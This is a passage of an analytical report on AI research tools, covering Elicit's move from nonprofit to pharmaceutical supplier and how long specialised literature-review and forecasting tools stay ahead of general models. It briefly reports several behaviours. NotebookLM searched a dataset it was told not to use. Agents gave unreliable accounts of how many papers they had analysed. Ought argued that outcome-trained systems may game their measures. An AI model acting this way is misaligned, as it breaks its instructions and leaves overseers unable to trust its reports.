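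Outside testers have disagreed about how much checking the extracted data needs. The German consulting firm VDI/VDE, whose results Elicit published, counted 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones in a review of educational interventions. In an August 2024 preprint, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that Elicit gave better answers than their own setups using GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is direct, but GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old.

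Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested Elicit on randomized trials and concluded that people still had to verify its results, especially for items such as the intervention and its effect. The Cochrane study's 95.6 percent accuracy covers methods, participants and interventions, but not the measured effects, which medical reviews usually aim to find.

Reviewers can check extracted values much faster when each one is linked to a supporting quotation. In Elicit, clicking on a value shows the passage, table or figure it came from. This feature is mostly interface work, which a frontier developer could copy, and Consensus already does something similar for citations.

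### The written report

In March 2025, Elicit compared whole reports from its own tool and its rivals. It recruited 17 researchers with PhDs, none of them active Elicit users, who asked questions in their own fields and rated 29 Elicit reports and 120 from rivals. On a scale from 0 to 10, overall quality averaged 7.3 for Elicit, 6.8 for Undermind, 6.1 for ChatGPT's deep research and 5.4 for Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Gemini averaged 3.9, but on only 11 reports. The median evaluator expected Elicit to save 16 hours on a systematic review and ChatGPT to save 6.

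The differences in accuracy were much smaller, and most weren't statistically significant. For each report's main answer, Elicit scored 4.3 and both ChatGPT and Undermind scored 4.0. On the five most important claims in each report, Elicit scored 4.3 out of 5 and ChatGPT 4.2. Evaluators liked that Elicit used only academic sources, showed exact quotations and laid out its methods and tables clearly. They preferred some rivals for their introductions and range of papers.

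Elicit designed this test, paid the evaluators and used the same people for several rounds while it improved its reports. It argues that the payment didn't determine the results, since evaluators sometimes rated rivals higher and gave reasons for every rating. Even if the scores are accurate, they are for ChatGPT running on o3-mini, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that a general assistant was already nearly as accurate as Elicit on the main points in early 2025, and that Elicit's lead was mostly in how easily a researcher could use and check the report.

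Later tests of synthesis were less favorable to all the tools. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the full text of all 102 Spanish plume articles, which removed the access problem. All three tools identified the 18 articles that discussed the plume substantially, but they also labeled between 40 and 79 percent of the articles that mentioned it only in passing as substantial. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written them, and found them largely accurate but short on insight.

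SciConBench, a live benchmark hosted at Princeton, has more than 9,000 questions paired with conclusions written by experts. When the test blocked web pages that gave the answer away, agents' conclusions scored low on factual agreement with the experts'. Such blocking is sensible because instructions alone can fail. In the Spanish plume study, NotebookLM's search used the public dataset behind the original review despite an instruction not to, so the researchers had to leave its search results out.

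### Records that other people can check

Systematic reviewers have to show how they reached their answer. Under PRISMA 2020, a widely used reporting guideline, they should document their searches, screening methods and reasons for excluding papers. AI-based semantic search, which matches meaning instead of exact words, can find papers that a keyword query misses, but it conflicts with these requirements because it's harder to repeat and explain. In October 2025, Elicit added keyword searches, which anyone can rerun, alongside semantic search in its systematic reviews. In May 2026, it also began recording the reasons for excluding papers, with supporting quotations.

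Elicit argues that general assistants are unusable for systematic reviews because they don't follow a standardized process, and that a review's PRISMA compliance is "a property of the process that produced it". Elicit sells such a process, but independent tests partly support its complaint. Gemini listed only 16 of the 35 Spanish plume articles it reported as passing its screening, so nobody could check the other 19. In Devani and Fox's test, Claude's results changed slightly when the same prompt was run again, though ChatGPT's did not.

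But users can keep records without a specialist company by setting up a coding agent to save every query and decision to a file. A fixed keyword query will also run the same way whoever wrote it, though writing a good one is still difficult. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) contains 1,212 reviews with the search queries experts designed for them. The paper's experiments found limitations in queries that a model wrote without examples. The collection is free to use, so it could help frontier developers improve their search as much as it helps outside projects.

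### Specialist indexes and fixed workflows

The librarian Aaron Tay, whose tests of Consensus and Undermind came up earlier, has made the best-known case for specialized academic search. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, written around the launch of GPT-5, he preferred academic tools to the deep research features of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, partly because of the risk of invented references. An academic tool with its own database can rule these out by giving each piece of text an identifier. The model writes only the identifier next to a claim, and the software then replaces it with the full citation or flags it if it isn't in the database.

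Even so, Tay estimated that in the best tools, sources supported only about 80 percent of the claims that cited them. Tay therefore recommends using the reports to get oriented in an unfamiliar field, through their timelines, foundational papers and open questions, and then reading the papers. Occasional errors matter less when the user will read the sources anyway.

The opposing argument is that developers built the fixed steps in these tools for weaker models. A 2023 model needed software to control when it searched, what it screened and how it cited sources. A model trained to plan its own research may do better with a good search tool and fewer instructions.

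*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question because it gives general and specialized agents access to the same collection of papers. Ai2 built both the benchmark and Asta, a family of research agents that includes a version of Scholar QA, so it is testing its own products, although the code and logs are public. The general agents ran in simple loops such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Scores are out of 100.

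| Task | Ai2's specialized agent | Best general agent with models before GPT-5 | Best general agent with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding computer science papers | 39.7 | 22.1 | 26.4 |
| Finding biology papers | 90.7 | 66.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering research questions with citations | 87.9 | 78.3 | 79.8 |

Ai2's engineering clearly added something, because its Paper Finder won both search tasks with older and cheaper models than GPT-5. On computer science papers, it cost about 6 cents a question, against 43 cents for ReAct with GPT-5. Its lead there is larger than the margin of error, unlike its lead on the 75 biology questions. Ai2's table-building agent also beat the best general agent, by 42.6 to 32.9.

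Paper Finder's measured advantage depends on whether the benchmark's instructions are fair. Ai2's August 2025 announcement, *AstaBench*, originally reported that Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as its closest rival on computer science papers. By October, Ai2 had rewritten the task instructions to reflect the scoring more fairly, and the lead had fallen to about 50%. Paper Finder's own score hadn't changed, because it had never used the faulty part of the instructions.

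On written answers, Elicit and another commercial tool, SciSpace, scored about 85, close to Scholar QA. OpenAI's deep research scored 79.4, almost the same as ReAct with GPT-5. The leading tools were ahead mostly because they scored higher on citations, which fits what Elicit's evaluators had liked in March.

Most of Ai2's specialized agents did worse when they ran on GPT-5 than on earlier models. Scholar QA's score fell only slightly, from 87.7 to 85.9, but ReAct's average on the literature tasks rose from 46.8 with o3 to 54.6 with GPT-5. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for simple loops like ReAct. If so, and if the trend continues, they see "diminishing value in application-specific workflows". They were speculating from one generation of models, but the companies that build workflows seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Elicit introduced a research agent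 in December 2025, replaced its limits on particular workflows with a monthly usage pool in June 2026, and began letting other people's agents use its search and other functions in July.

Tay's argument is stronger for the index than for the workflow. A general agent that can search a good index gets most of the benefit, and its citations could also be checked automatically with the identifier method. An outside project that owns such an index can therefore be useful to the assistants that compete with it. Ai2 made Scholar QA's code and paper indexes public, so anyone can use them without asking (Singh, 2025, *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution*).

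Ai2 keeps adding to Asta. In October 2026, it reported that Asta's Fast mode could write cited reports with a model that users can download. In November, it used its *Asta* page to announce Theorizer, which connects papers to possible explanations for researchers to test. Neither is a step in an ordinary literature review, or at least not one that Elicit and the general assistants were competing over in 2025.

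### How long the leads lasted

Specialist tools seem to have kept their lead over general assistants in finding and summarizing the main papers for between 5 and 16 months. Elicit was ahead of ChatGPT in Elicit's own test of March 2025. ChatGPT-5, available since August 2025, beat Elicit in the cardiology comparison published in July 2026. The two tests measured different things, so the range is rough. In the earlier worked example, with d at 0.4, a lead of that length would put the cost of each added hour between about $12.50 and $40.

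The specialist tools also improved over this period. Elicit reports that the share of irrelevant abstracts it correctly rejected rose from 62.8 percent in March 2025 to 92.5 percent in May 2026, while its screening recall rose from 93.6 to 96.9 percent. The two tests used different sets of reviews, which may explain some of the change. Extraction accuracy rose from 94 to about 96 percent, so specialist tools have little room to stay ahead on simple facts. General assistants can now do most of that extraction and a first round of screening, provided someone checks the criteria and the numbers.

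The gap has narrowed much less for complete, repeatable searches. GPT-5.6, the model behind Codex in the Spanish plume test, was newer than any model in AstaBench, yet without a library login it missed 60 of the 102 articles. With the login it missed 20, which is still too many for a systematic review. An outside project could still add a lot by negotiating access to full texts and keeping good records, though a university library may be better placed to negotiate.

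## Elicit's path from nonprofit research tool to pharmaceutical supplier

Elicit is the best-documented case of a safety-motivated tool that frontier developers later competed with. Its founders have publicly explained their decisions at nearly every stage, including some that didn't work out.

### From experiments with people to a product

Andreas Stuhlmüller started Ought after a postdoc at Stanford because he thought that academics struggle to hire good engineers and that it was too early for an AI startup. Jungwon Byun, who had worked in financial technology, joined around 2019. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, they describe early experiments in which people stood in for AI systems. One person read a whole text, and another who had read only part of it had to judge the first person's work. Ought ran these experiments to prepare for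 a time when an AI would have read far more than the human checking its work.

The safety argument grew out of this work. Developers can train an AI on its final results or on the steps it takes to reach them. Ought argued in 2022 that a powerful system trained on results may learn to game whatever measure its developers use, while people can check a system built from steps they understand. Checking steps also suits long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody learns the outcome in time to train on it. Ought feared that developers who settled on training by results would find it hard to go back. So it wanted Elicit both to increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and to serve as a working example of a safer way to build AI.

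The first version of Elicit was a forecasting assistant. The founders had considered literature review but chose geopolitical forecasting because they expected many other people to build literature review tools. After a few months they decided that forecasters were held back more by the research than by the probabilities. Meanwhile, people kept signing up on a nearly blank web page, and when asked on a form why they had come, most said they wanted help with literature reviews. Stuhlmüller built a prototype in a weekend. It often returned irrelevant papers, and the team printed out bad results and put them on the wall as a source of "constant shame".

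The founders therefore first guessed that substitution would be high, but they recall that nobody else was really building such a tool when they started. Both can be true if competitors were going to build one later.

### Becoming a company

In 2022 Ought wrote that, as a nonprofit, it did not have to make a commercially successful product, though it hoped to make a widely used one. In September 2023 its board sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of the staff moved there. The directors were Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the Forethought appendices discussed above. Ought (2023) stated that the directors had no conflicts of interest in the new company and had used an independent valuation. Ought kept an equity stake of undisclosed size.

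The board argued that a company could raise the money to grow, and that the stake was a prudent investment for Ought. It expected Ought to do very little for a few years, and perhaps to resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. The near-closure of the research lab is a downside of scaling up the product. But if the stake pays off, the same donations will have funded two rounds of work.

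Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by the investment firm Fifty Years, with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among the investors. It had 200,000 monthly users, including people at OpenAI and the drug companies Genentech and Novartis. About two weeks later, Elicit still said that part of its role in AI safety was to set an example. It said users would see that they could demand transparency, other companies would learn how to provide it, and the frontier developers would support them.

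Byun said in 2024 that becoming a company had changed little, because the team was already shipping features every week as a nonprofit. The change did make it explicit that Elicit would be "opinionated about how we make money" and would do so in a way that fit its mission. Some venture capitalists had told the founders that researchers have no money and suggested building a legal assistant instead. The founders thought this was shortsighted, because research and development is such a large part of the economy that faster discoveries would be very valuable. According to the podcast's host, Elicit's revenue had reached $1 million within four months.

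In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a $100 million valuation, and reported more than 400,000 monthly users. It promised to expand beyond academic research to the decisions organizations would face as AI reshaped the economy, possibly as early as 2027.

### Why health economics

Health economists at a pharmaceutical company estimate how cost-effective its drugs are. They combine published studies with economic models, indirect comparisons with other treatments, insurance claims and health records. The update log from Elicit (2026) lists a guide for these users as early as March 2024, so Elicit knew about this market long before making it a priority.

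Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from its April investor update, says the company chose pharmaceutical work because it is valuable, matters in its own right and requires reasoning across science, economics and regulation. Estimates in this work are also hard to check, which makes it useful practice for the kind of question Elicit ultimately cares about. The company reported enterprise agreements with about 30 percent of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies, or roughly six. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, published the same month, drew on more than 500 conversations with drug companies and outside advisers.

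Elicit told its investors about three ways in which the market fits its mission badly.

- Much of the work is persuasion, since the drug company wants the authorities to agree that its product is worth paying for. Elicit proposes to help regulators as well, so that each side holds the other to a higher standard. That could work, but it needs regulators as customers, and the excerpt names none.
- Apart from helping with biological risks created by AI, health economics isn't central to managing the arrival of advanced AI. Elicit plans to add other sectors for this reason.
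- Clinical data and insurance claims give the answers some grounding that the hardest decisions in geopolitics or AI alignment lack. Elicit thinks this is probably an advantage for now, because it makes the problem more tractable.

In the update, Elicit's median guess for when frontier developers would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AIs is around 2030. Elicit therefore planned to finish proving itself in health economics while automating its own operations and expanding into policy, government and other industries sooner than a startup normally would. It admitted that customer relationships are hard to speed up with AI.

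### Which way revenue pulled

Paying customers have kept Elicit close to its founders' original technical problem. Drug companies have to defend their claims to regulators and payers, so they want to know exactly what a tool read and what it did with it. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller describes asking several research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many they had analyzed, models replied that they hadn't done all 100. To address this, Elicit's agent writes out the steps in a small programming language, and ordinary software then runs them. Byun said this lets a customer apply the same process to the ten-thousandth document as to the first. A nonprofit could have built this too, but customers who answer to regulators give the team a strong reason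 to get it right.

The effect on whom Elicit serves looks less favorable. In 2022 a reader worried that Elicit might speed up AI development more than AI safety. Ought replied that it would focus on safety research, especially conceptual work, but admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well. But in its 2026 investor update, Elicit said it couldn't start with problems that lacked good revenue potential, and few conceptual safety researchers can pay as much as a drug company.

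Elicit's products over the following months were mostly for drug developers. In August 2026, it launched its Research Agent with a test of advice on pharmaceutical decisions, and in September it used papers on lung cancer to illustrate a team library. On 4 December, the industries menu on Elicit's website listed pharma, academia, medtech and consumer goods, but not government or policy. The newest post on its product blog, from 30 September, announced research that runs on a schedule. Eight months is a short time to win government customers, and some contracts may be private. A consulting firm had also used Elicit to inform German education policy by early 2025. But the public record doesn't yet show the expansion that was supposed to bring the company back towards its main purpose.

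Customers seem to have influenced Elicit's direction even within the drug industry. By June it was working with seven of the top 20 companies, and Byun said this work was most concentrated in early-stage research, such as choosing which biological mechanism a drug should target. Early-stage research involves less persuasion than health economics, so it avoids the first of the three problems, but it doesn't address the second.

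A funder worried about AI would give the highest weight, *v* in the earlier formula, to decisions by governments and AI companies over the next few years. Stuhlmüller said much the same in June, adding that the big decisions were still to come. On that view, Elicit's pharmaceutical business is valuable mainly because it pays for a company that could help with those decisions later. The business has to grow quickly enough for Elicit to help in time, and Elicit has to still want to help by then. Elicit at least described this problem in writing to its investors, which should make the company less likely to forget it.

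The attempt to change how developers train AI has gone worse. Stuhlmüller joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive", though he thinks their reasons for checking how an AI reaches its answers still hold. He guesses that the large developers grade final outputs heavily and invest little in evaluating the process. Anthropic had recently released a feature for running fixed workflows that seemed to resemble Elicit's approach, but he hadn't followed it closely. Anthropic may have built it only because it ran into the same practical problem.

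### Who built what first

A comparison of release dates shows a clear early lead for Elicit in some features and none in others.

| Feature | Elicit | Earliest comparable product named here |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers with citations | By 2022 | Perplexity, by 2022 |
| Facts from many papers in one table | By February 2024 | Google's Literature Insights, May 2026 |
| Long reports with citations | February 2025 | Google's Deep Research, December 2024 |
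| Flexible research agent | December 2025 | ChatGPT's deep research, February 2025 |

Elicit released its table feature at least 27 months before a frontier developer released a dedicated one. The lead was shorter in practice, because people could paste papers into a chatbot and ask for a table long before May 2026. Since early 2025, Elicit has more often followed other developers. It began rebuilding its product around agents in March or April 2025, soon after OpenAI's launch, and Byun recalled that this felt late at the time. Elicit had built mostly for deeper research until February 2026, when it added cited answers that arrive in about 10 seconds.

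The best evidence that anyone copied Elicit comes from *Why I Think Academic Deep Research* (Tay, 2025). It describes the established databases Primo, Web of Science and Scopus as following the lead of newcomers such as Elicit, Scite Assistant and Consensus when they added AI-written answers with citations. Tay is probably right that the newcomers came first, having tried many of these products as they appeared. But the database owners may not have copied them, because ChatGPT's popularity gave every owner a reason to add something similar. Even if the owners did copy the newcomers, they could have copied Scite or Consensus if Elicit hadn't existed.

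There is better evidence that others would have built much of it anyway. When Tay tried Undermind in early 2024, it clearly outperformed Elicit's search at finding relevant papers and leaving out irrelevant ones. Stanford and FutureHouse were also working on automated research reports, with STORM and PaperQA2, before OpenAI popularized them. In the drug industry, Causaly's *Introducing Agentic Research* advertises research agents to the same kind of customer. Database owners can buy tools as well as copy them. Digital Science (2026), which owns the research database Dimensions, announced in October that it was acquiring the research assistant Jenni AI.

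Elicit had users at OpenAI and an investor at Google, so both companies had the chance to learn from it. No public document shows that either company designed anything differently as a result.

### A low and a high estimate

Published figures put Elicit's monthly users at about 1,500 at the start of 2022, 200,000 in September 2023 and 400,000 in February 2025. If the number grew linearly between those dates and then stayed level until August 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT-5, which later beat Elicit in the cardiology test, the total is roughly 9.5 million user-months. A user-month is one person using Elicit for one month. The other inputs below are guesses because nobody has published measurements of them.

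In the low estimate, Elicit's advantage ended in early 2024, when a rival already searched better, which leaves 2.9 million user-months to count. If each user saved 15 minutes a month compared with the best alternative, and other startups would have supplied 80 percent of that benefit, Elicit saved users about 145,000 additional hours.

In the high estimate, Elicit's advantage lasted until August 2025, each user saved an hour a month, and others would have supplied only 30 percent of those savings. Elicit then added about 6.7 million hours, 46 times the low estimate. Each of these three assumptions differs between the two estimates by a factor of three to four, so settling any one of them would still leave a wide range.

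The low reading seems closer to the truth for people who wanted a quick answer with sources, since Perplexity offered one just as early. The high reading is more plausible for people who extracted data from dozens of papers, because they had few good alternatives before 2025. Elicit hasn't published how many of its users are in each group.

Neither figure includes the pharmaceutical work, where customers have different alternatives. Byun said Elicit mostly replaces spending on outside services, so without it the companies would probably have paid consultants, bought a rival's agents or used a general assistant. The benchmark *BioDecisionBench* has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of failed reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit's agent raised 76.7 percent of the key considerations, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 Max. But Elicit wrote the benchmark and, according to its update log,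 the agent's models were trained on it. If they were trained on the same 40 tasks, the comparison is very weak evidence. Even if the scores are taken at face value, the general model already provides most of what Elicit does.

Elicit could narrow the range with data it already has or could easily collect. It used to ask people on its sign-up form why they had come, and it could add a question about what they would use otherwise. It also knows how many subscribers left after OpenAI released its big improvements in February and August 2025. Elicit now claims more than 5 million researchers on its home page but gives no time period, so the figure doesn't show whether people stayed.

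An older pricing change might be even more informative. Until 25 July 2024, users paid for searches and summaries with credits, and those who ran out temporarily lost access to much of the tool. Users who came back later and ran the same searches probably had no good alternative, while many of those who never repeated them had presumably found the papers elsewhere or hadn't needed them much.

It is harder to find out whether Elicit improves decisions, which matters most for its mission. A drug company could have several teams write down which target or trial design they prefer, then give some teams a report from Elicit and others a report from a general assistant, and ask again. If both groups change their minds equally often and for equally good reasons, the low reading is right for this market too. If the teams using Elicit more often drop a plan that independent experts consider flawed,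 Elicit is adding something that hours saved don't measure. Finding out whether the drugs work would take years longer, probably past the 2030 date in Elicit's forecast.

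## How long specialized AI forecasters stay ahead of plain models

Elicit's founders left forecasting for literature review, but a tool's advantage is easier to measure in forecasting. Testers can give a plain model and an elaborate system the same questions on the same day, then check which one's probabilities were closer to what happened, without having to judge whether a report reads well.

### From a question to a probability

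An AI forecaster starts with a question that has a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. It searches for evidence, usually recent news, and a model uses it to estimate a probability. Because any single run can go wrong, the system repeats the reasoning several times, often with different models, and combines the answers, for example by taking the median. Some systems then correct for past overconfidence or keep the probability within set limits. The limits reduce the damage from an occasional serious error, such as misreading a rule, because a confident mistake can lose far more points than a confident correct forecast gains. Halawi and others described a system with most of these parts in 2024.

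In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial version, from the startup FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7 percent chance. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

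The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Everybody scores well on easy questions, so a score means little without other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

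### Template bots in the Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for bots since 2024, with prizes of $175,000 a year according to its *FutureEval* (2026). Metaculus also enters its own simple template bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, these bots generally search the internet, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a combination of the five answers. The prompt has the model consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how events might lead to a yes or a no. The prompt has stayed much the same since 2024, while the model and sometimes the search service vary, so the template bots show what a model can do with little help.

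The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten of the best human forecasters on Metaculus, known as Pros, answered 99 of them, chosen at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of ten bots, chosen for their results on the other questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

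| Tournament | Place of a leading template bot | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 4th | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6th | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 1st | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 2nd of 96 | −20.0 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | −1.25 |

If the Pros gave an event an 80 percent chance and it happened, the bots would score −20 for a forecast of about 65 percent and −1.25 for one of 79 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank again in the summer tournament, to −0.26. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individual Pros still look slightly better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Which bots are on the team also matters, since a team of all 274 summer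 bots scored −12.08.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with the public on about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he treats such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

The template bots' fall from first place to 18th suggests that scaffolds have become more valuable, though by less than the change in rank implies. Most of the fall came in the second half of 2025. The later drop from 14th of 134 to 18th of 173 reflects a larger field, since both ranks are just outside the top tenth.

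The entrants also had newer models. The best template bot in the spring ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Metaculus doesn't change its own bots during a season, but entrants can switch models partway through. So the rankings mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the model.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

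In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 of the platform's own analyses, notes that simple bots running a frontier model could finish in the top five. Automated searches for better prompts couldn't raise a weaker model to the same level. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey used a frontier model, and differences between scaffolds became clear only then. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* draws the same conclusion.

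In that season, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 also beat the template bot running the same model, by 5 to 11 points per question. If the template bot gave a 70 percent probability to the outcome that occurred, a gain of that size would raise it to between 74 and 78 percent. This is a real improvement, but many decisions would be the same at 70 percent as at 76.

The template bot already receives a summary of the news, so the 5 to 11 points are what a scaffold adds beyond basic search. Metaculus reports that removing search from another system, AIA Forecaster, made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. But general assistants can now search the web too, so an outside project can't count ordinary search as an advantage.

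A plain model can also improve just by reasoning for longer. Among the template bots in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at its high reasoning setting and 4.6 at its standard one. That gain of almost 7 points is within the range that a good scaffold adds, although the two gains were measured on questions from different seasons. All eight models that Metaculus tried at both settings did better at the higher one. Anyone willing to pay for the extra computing can get this gain without writing any software.

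Nobody has established which parts of a scaffold improve forecasts most. The fall 2025 prize winners called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bot makers, and used more sources. But in the spring survey, Metaculus tested 33 features and found that none had a statistically significant link to the score after correcting for the number of tests.

The hours that developers spent on their bots barely correlated with results in fall 2025. Some makers of top-ten bots had spent less than 40 hours, while others had spent more than four months of full-time work. In spring 2026, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots. This suggests that a grant for another accurate bot would mostly pay for work that people would do anyway in their spare time.

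### The lead in months

The time before plain models catch up with a specialized forecaster is

months ahead = the scaffold's gain ÷ plain models' monthly improvement

If a scaffold improves the Brier score by 0.010 and plain models improve by 0.015 a year, the scaffold is 8 months ahead.

In the Metaculus tournaments, frontier models without elaborate scaffolds have been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and scaffolds add 5 to 11 points. At that rate, a scaffold worth 5 points puts a forecaster about 5.6 months ahead of plain models, and one worth 11 points puts it about 12 months ahead. The middle of the range gives roughly 9 months, which is also Metaculus's estimate.

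That estimate may be too high for an ordinary project, because it uses the five best bots from a large field in a single season, and some of them were probably lucky as well as good. But several people in the field told Alexander in July 2026 that nine months was too low. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models only about six months behind. It gave no calculation, and the figures are too rough to show that the lead is shrinking. A lead of six to twelve months seems a fair estimate.

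The formula describes a forecaster that is never updated. One built in January would fall behind plain models between July and the following January. Rebuilding it on each new model would preserve the lead, unless developers trained the forecaster's steps into the model itself, as OpenAI did for deep research.

The lead in accuracy could also disappear because there is little left to gain. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes in July, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is chance. If they are right, the scaffold's gain and the models' monthly improvement will both approach zero. The lead in months, which is the first divided by the second, might still be long, but the difference in accuracy would be too small to matter. The near-draws of 2026 fit their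 prediction, but they would also be expected if AI were on its way to surpassing the best humans.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, doesn't offer the same comparison, because each entrant to its main leaderboard chooses both the model and the tools. But it can be used to make a similar estimate for the gap between AI and people. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. At the measured improvement of 0.016 a year, closing the gap would take 15 months, until January 2027. The institute's own trend line pointed to late 2026. It announced probable parity in July 2026. The estimates were too late by four to six months, which is respectable for a forecast of this kind but nearly as long as the lead that a funder would be paying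 for.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is a perfect score and 50 is the score for an uninformed guess.

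The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the startup Cassi first among the AI entries. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards outdated or irrelevant results, and has several models forecast. Another model then weighs their reasoning. The system's overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), as was the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On 11 August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6 on the market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

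Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasting, but the institute accepts that its own statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

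Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) correctly reported that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Their score then fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts had not changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the fall to the index, which the benchmark rescales as the pool of questions gets harder.

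Dominus also found that ForecastBench's own simple models would typically have scored better on market questions by copying the market price they were given. Forecasters see the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and copying it would score about 70.9. The simple models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is close to guessing.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat it in uncorrected tests, which deserve some weight because other people had singled out those two beforehand. So the simple models got most of their apparent skill on these questions from the people who had set the price.

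Claims of parity based on older questions are less trustworthy than either benchmark. A model may have learned the outcome in training, and it can't reliably forecast as if it hadn't. Metaculus cites an experiment in which telling models to do so still left a 52 percent gap in Brier score. Testers can restrict search to web pages saved on the day the question was written, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

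### What is on offer in late 2026

As described earlier, Google Finance and ChatGPT have shown users betting odds instead of their own forecasts. But general models may soon forecast well themselves; Alexander expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026. The ForecastBench entries from xAI and Google DeepMind show that frontier developers are working on forecasting directly, though these entries are not products. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave free API credits to entrants in the spring tournament, according to Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*.

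The specialized startups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell forecasts on demand and offer conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. All three gave probabilities and reasons for Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents them alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch also publishes comparisons of general models as forecasters. It warns readers to check when each model's training ended, because a more recently trained model has training data that covers more recent events. Metaculus runs tournaments for clients and sells private forecasting sites and access to its Pros, according to the menu above *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

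Private developers can make a lot of money from accurate forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. Even if the system is worse than this story suggests, a forecaster that beats the market can cover its costs by betting, so philanthropists have little reason to pay for general accuracy.

Customers pay less reliably for forecasts on the questions that safety-motivated funders care about most. Policy choices require conditional forecasts, and AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November article. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If a bad economy makes one party more likely to win an election, that party's victory will predict a bad economy without causing it.

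The institute has been using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can tell the two apart. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, which they can't do with an election.

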